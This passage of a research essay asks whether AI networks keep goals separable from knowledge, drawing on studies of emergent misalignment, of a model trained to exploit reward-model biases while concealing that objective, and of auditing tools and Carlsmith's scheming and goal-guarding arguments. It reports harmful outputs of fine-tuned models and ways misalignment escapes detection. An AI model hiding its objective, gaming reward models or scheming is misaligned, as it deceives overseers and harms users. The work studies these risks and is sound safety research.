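Other groups have made networks trained by gradient descent less tangled. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested each weight by changing it and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same thing. In the Picbreeder networks, 57 to 86% of weights passed. In networks trained by gradient descent, the best results were 18 to 28%, achieved by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others. Three standard ways of removing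 weights gave 0%. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each image. The measure is rough because a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that learned to compress its activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular internals. With the same method, a small transformer learning modular division needed less than a tenth of the training to solve new problems. So gradient descent doesn't always produce a fractured network, although ordinary training may often do so.

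The evidence from large models is much less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got 10 when adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms for adding different things. But a single unreliable mechanism could also fail more often on less familiar wording. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which could mean that its mechanisms had merged or that it had enough separate ones to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues also cite the bags of heuristics that models use for arithmetic and Othello. These are good evidence of fracture, but they don't show that changing a model's goal would damage its knowledge.

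### Transformers and independent factors

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. Each step combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols, and nothing in the data indicated that a symbol had five parts.

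To predict the next symbol, a network has to track the state of all five processes. Tracking every combination of states together takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, because each process has a three-dimensional state space. Tracking each process separately takes only two dimensions per process, or ten in total. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations should take 10 dimensions if the representation is separate and 135 if it is combined. In the trained network it took 11, and the dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles.

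The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first and added others only later in training. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separating the parts of the world, and present this as a reason for optimism in response to Kumar and colleagues.

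In related work, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on data from two interacting agents developed separable linear representations of each agent's beliefs. But both studies used synthetic data, and the separated representations were of the state of the world or the beliefs of others, so neither shows that a network separates its own objective from its knowledge.

The two sets of findings probably conflict less than they seem to. In the transformer experiments, the five processes varied independently in the training data. The skull's mouth never moved in training, so representing it separately from the rest of the face didn't help a network. This fits Kashtan and Alon's explanation that modules form around things that vary separately. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would give a network a more unified representation.

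### What each view can conclude

Superposition does not undermine the case for a reusable planner. Wentworth's proposal requires that someone can find and replace the target, which can be possible even if the target is spread over thousands of neurons or overlaps slightly with other features. The work on transformers also gives some reason to expect planners to store their changing subgoals separately, but much less reason to expect this of a final goal that stayed the same throughout training.

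Shard theorists can use the skull example to argue that training on one fixed objective may leave no place in the network to change that objective without changing other things too. But they can't infer that a network has many motives from the fact that its representations are distributed. A network could spread one goal over 1,000 neurons, or keep ten context-dependent motives in ten separate neurons.

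The view that the goal is an input fits these results best. Goal-conditioned training varies the goal independently of the world, just as the transformer experiments varied their five processes independently of each other. This favors representing the current goal separately. But the argument applies only to a goal that varies, so a bias or standing objective that stays constant could still be entangled with everything else.

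### Measuring entanglement

To distinguish harmless overlap from entanglement, researchers could look for the edit that does the least damage. Let S(e) be an agent's success at a new goal after edit e, and let K(e) be its accuracy on questions about the world that matter for both the old goal and the new one. The cost of reaching a success rate s is

D(s) = the smallest value of K(no edit) − K(e) among edits with S(e) ≥ s.

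Suppose the first edit that achieves 90% success reduces accuracy from 95% to 80%. The researchers would then adjust the edit to protect the agent's knowledge, as in the door example. If another edit achieves 90% success with 94% accuracy, most of the damage came from correctable overlap. If thousands of attempts all leave accuracy near 80%, the goal is probably entangled with that knowledge, but this wouldn't be proof because a better edit might exist.

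Network width provides another test. Random overlaps are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so a network four times as wide should have about half the interference from the same edit. If the goal and the knowledge depend on the same variable, extra width won't separate them.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a method that doesn't require finding the goal first. They retrained the skull networks on part of the image to open the mouth and then to close it, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the face stayed nearly intact in the evolved network but steadily degraded in the one trained by gradient descent. The one weight that controlled the evolved network's mouth was not among those that changed most, so the network wasn't simply adjusting that weight. When the researchers instead painted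 an X on one side of the skull, both networks degraded. Adding spare neurons to the evolved network also made it forget more.

Researchers could do the same with an agent's goal. They would repeatedly train the agent towards a new goal and back in some situations, and check whether its knowledge of other situations survived. They would have to make the changes gradually, because a large change of goal could damage the agent's knowledge even if the two were separable to begin with. In a simpler experiment, Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, then retrained it on positive numbers to give a flatter slope. Changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 in one step damaged its answers for negative numbers, but five or more smaller steps did little harm.

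## How much separation does the understanding-without-caring argument need?

People who argue that an AI may understand human values without caring about them could be claiming at least four things, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | What it says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Module | The network has a goal module, which could hold any objective | The objective has no single location, or the rest of the network works well only with certain objectives |
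| Separable objective | A small edit can change the objective and leave the network's knowledge intact | Every small edit that changes the objective also damages knowledge |
| Same knowledge | Two systems can know nearly the same things and use them for different ends | Systems that know nearly the same things always use them for the same ends |
| No guarantee | Knowing what people value does not by itself make a system act on it | Nothing can know what people value without acting on it |

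Each claim implies the one below it. For example, if an edit changes a network's objective and nothing else, the original and edited networks have the same knowledge but different objectives. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks might use the same knowledge differently even though no small edit would turn one into the other.

The no-guarantee claim is very hard to deny. A con artist may know what a lonely widower hopes for and use that knowledge to empty his bank account. Similarly, an AI that predicts people only needs to know what they judge to be wrong, which is a fact about them like any other. It doesn't need to make those judgments itself, so this is compatible with some philosophers' view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it.

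However, the no-guarantee claim would still be true if 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced an AI that cared about people. To support their warning about AI, Yudkowsky and Soares need the same-knowledge claim and a reason to expect that training will produce an AI that doesn't care, but they don't need the AI to have a goal module.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence for the same-knowledge claim comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with an insecure program. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

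Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model misaligned, although a reward contains far less information about how to misbehave than a written example does.

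The effect is common but not universal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) but found it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. These limits matter for estimating how often fine-tuning goes wrong, but the same-knowledge claim needs only some clear cases.

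### Whether the models kept their knowledge

A model that has merely become worse at answering questions would not be a clear case, so we need separate measurements of ability. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the area that the fine-tuning had covered. If a model misbehaved at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, its score was

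Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. They also tested the models on science questions, mathematics problems and following instructions.

Llama-3.3-70B had an average Δ of 0.31 and lost only 1.7 percentage points on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B had the highest Δ, 0.57, but it lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3-8B had a Δ of 0.24 and its ability scores rose slightly, but the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 27 points, which did not show up in the ability tests. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed.

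The kind of training data also affects how much knowledge a model keeps after fine-tuning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a malicious character's responses caused almost no change in scores on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered them.

These tests give little evidence about whether a model still knows what people value. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge and conduct more directly in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on five sets of wrong answers to mathematics problems, ranging from nearly correct to nonsensical. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest set to over 60% with the worst, while MMLU scores barely changed. The model's own answers to new mathematics problems were wrong in the same way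 as its training answers. But when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the right one a higher probability.

So this model had information about the right answer but didn't act on it, a small-scale example of the no-guarantee claim. The evidence that its knowledge survived is somewhat mixed, because a truthfulness probe was worse at distinguishing the wrong answers from true ones after fine-tuning.

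### Models with a hidden objective

In emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour is a side effect, but Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, then had four teams try to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that predict human ratings and supply the reward during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and describe it in detail in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

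They first taught the model about some 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, by training it on invented documents about them. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and trained the model to prefer those that exploited more biases, leaving out five biases as a test. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing, after which automated questioning almost never got it to confess.

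The second stage also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often, though it knew about them only from the documents. Another version of this stage, which simply trained the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, made it exploit those five biases less often than before. Both versions started from a model that had read the same documents, so this is a fairly direct example of the same knowledge leading to different conduct. The researchers suspect that imperfect data filtering caused the drop, but that would explain why the conduct differed without weakening the example.

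Related models have also kept most of their abilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. On instruction-following tests, three of these models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. But the models sometimes made up facts or wandered off topic.

### Why this is not evidence of a goal module

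Suppose a grid agent has one part that predicts where each move leads and another part that is a table of 48 moves. If we retrain the table so that its moves lead to a new square, the agent's behavior changes completely while its predictions stay exactly as accurate. But we have to rewrite the whole table, and do so again for the next square. Fine-tuning can likewise change weights in many layers at once, so when a network keeps its knowledge through fine-tuning, we learn little about where its objective is, or whether it has one.

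Wang and colleagues found a much smaller intervention. They broke GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active in the misaligned fine-tuned copies. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is good evidence that some of what governs the model's conduct is causally separable. But the feature only makes a certain kind of character more or less prominent. It couldn't be used to give the model an arbitrary goal, such as maximising the number of libraries in the world, as a goal module could.

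Other results suggest that no single part controls misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general direction for misalignment that transferred between misaligned models. How badly a model answered a question depended strongly on how close the question was to the training data, measured in the original model's activations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had given equally many misaligned answers on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models' Δ differed by more than 0.2 for at least one kind of misbehaviour. If fine-tuning only turned up a single "evil" setting, we would expect models with the same overall rate to misbehave in more similar ways.

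### Carlsmith on goal slots

The "goal slot" that Belrose and Pope criticised is the same thing as a goal module. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith writes that people often imagine an AI with such a slot. They imagine that if training changes the contents of the slot, the rest of the AI immediately starts to serve the new goal.

Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and thinks it's very uncertain whether real AIs will have it. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. He thinks humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can plan for almost any task described to them, but may also want a cookie only because they just walked past the jar. He expects AIs at or somewhat above the human level to stay messy to some extent, because local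 rules are faster than explicit reasoning in familiar situations.

His example of a messy mind is Bob, an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred has the same general abilities, but he doesn't care about animals and loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals too gently and be distracted by horror. Bob has good reasons to do the job well, but his compassion affects what he notices and how he moves, so he can't simply apply his abilities to a new goal.

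Carlsmith points out that messiness doesn't remove the worry about AI, since humans are messy and still seek power. But he suggests that scheming may require a somewhat cleaner system than ordinary helpfulness does. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will serve its goals, and be ready to stop when that calculation changes.

Belrose and Pope's main reply was that a fully changeable goal slot is inefficient. That objection applies to clean systems but not to Carlsmith's messy ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they also argue that goals have no precise content. If nearly all the small black dots around a pond are flies, natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at black dots. They conclude that this imprecision is harmless, because a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to face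 is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters.

That standard is reasonable for a frog that stays in its pond, but it is less reassuring for an AI that gains options it never had in training.

### Whether understanding might bring some caring with it

Someone could accept the no-guarantee claim and still expect understanding and caring to develop together. A child learns what "cruel" means from people who wince at cruelty and try to stop it. A language model learns the word from text in which people mostly use it to condemn things. To predict this text, the model has to learn what people call cruel and produce condemnation where they would, so it may learn the concept together with a disposition to use it as people do. Bob's case also suggests that caring can improve understanding, because someone who is moved by suffering tends to notice more of it. If AIs are similar, making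 one indifferent to people might also make it worse at understanding them.

Emergent misalignment partly supports this view, because it suggests that networks learn dispositions together rather than one at a time. If a network had a slot that could hold any goal, "give bad medical advice" might be as easy to learn as "be harmful in general". But *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A related post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Training them required penalising changes to the model's behaviour in other areas. So the narrow combination is possible, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favour it.

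Knowledge and objectives are therefore likely to combine in a narrower range of ways than the module picture suggests, though that doesn't make the likely combinations safe. Human writing contains many characters who understand people well and harm them, and some of the fine-tuned models seem to have adopted such a character. Wang and colleagues found that models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

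Some caring might also be too little to change what an AI does. Suppose an AI scores each plan by adding its value for the AI's main objective to w times its value for people, where w measures how much the AI cares about them. Plan A is worth 5 for the main objective and 10 for people, and plan B is worth 8 and 2. The AI chooses plan A only if

5 + 10w > 8 + 2w,

which requires w to be above 0.375. An AI with w = 0.3 cares about people and still chooses the plan that is much worse for them.

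The opposing case is therefore strongest against the module claim. It also gives some reason to think that an AI that understands people well is less likely to be indifferent to them. But it would refute the same-knowledge claim only if differences in conduct disappeared as knowledge became more accurate, and the fine-tuned models are evidence against that.

### What depends on strong separation

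Some proposals for making AI safe depend on a separate goal module, even if the understanding-without-caring argument doesn't. Wentworth's plan to retarget the search, for instance, works only if researchers can find an AI's objective and replace it.

With a goal module, researchers would know where to look for a model's goal, though they would still have to decode it. Otherwise, they have to infer the goal from many pieces of evidence, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such inference could be objective. *AuditBench* measured how well this kind of inference works. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text. Tools that examined or changed the model's activations helped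 with some models but were less effective overall.

The replication of Marks and colleagues' model gives slightly more reason for optimism. The researchers found a single feature that was active when the model added movie recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and other things that reward models supposedly liked. It was also active on the documents that had described these biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

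Trying to replace an objective is easier than verifying that it has been replaced. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples, but Rao and colleagues found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also cite work by Dubiński and colleagues, in which further training on harmless data hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. That result fits the view that motivation is spread across contexts.

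A clean separation would also mean that new information changes an AI's plans but not its objective. The model with a hidden objective offers a partial test. Researchers showed it news articles reporting that either reward models or someone else, such as a mathematician, preferred a certain feature, such as bullet points. During training, the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, became more inclined to follow the reward models' preferences than other people's, by 11 percentage points. So it applied its objective to new facts to some extent, while the Llama version hardly did.

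Changing what a model knows can change how it behaves on unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained copies of a model on false versions of 12 recent news events. All the copies repeated the false claims, but those that still represented the true version internally gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). For 11 of the 12 events, the model became less misaligned when the training data described a world in which the false claim was true than when it contained instructions to assert the claim. Twelve events is a small sample, but a developer who updates a model's knowledge can't assume that its behavior will stay the same.

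Training a skill could have similar effects. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts his brain whenever he stacks better or worse than expected. If his values were stored separately from his skill, he could protect them by always trying his best, since the machine would have only his skill left to improve. Carlsmith thinks the man would more likely come to love good brickwork and be revolted by bad brickwork, and might no longer want to give the money away.

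Further training might change a goal even if it is stored in a separate slot. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that an AI which behaves well only to gain power later would behave the same way whether it ultimately wanted paperclips or staples. Training would then not select for one goal over the other, so the goal could drift without any change in behaviour.
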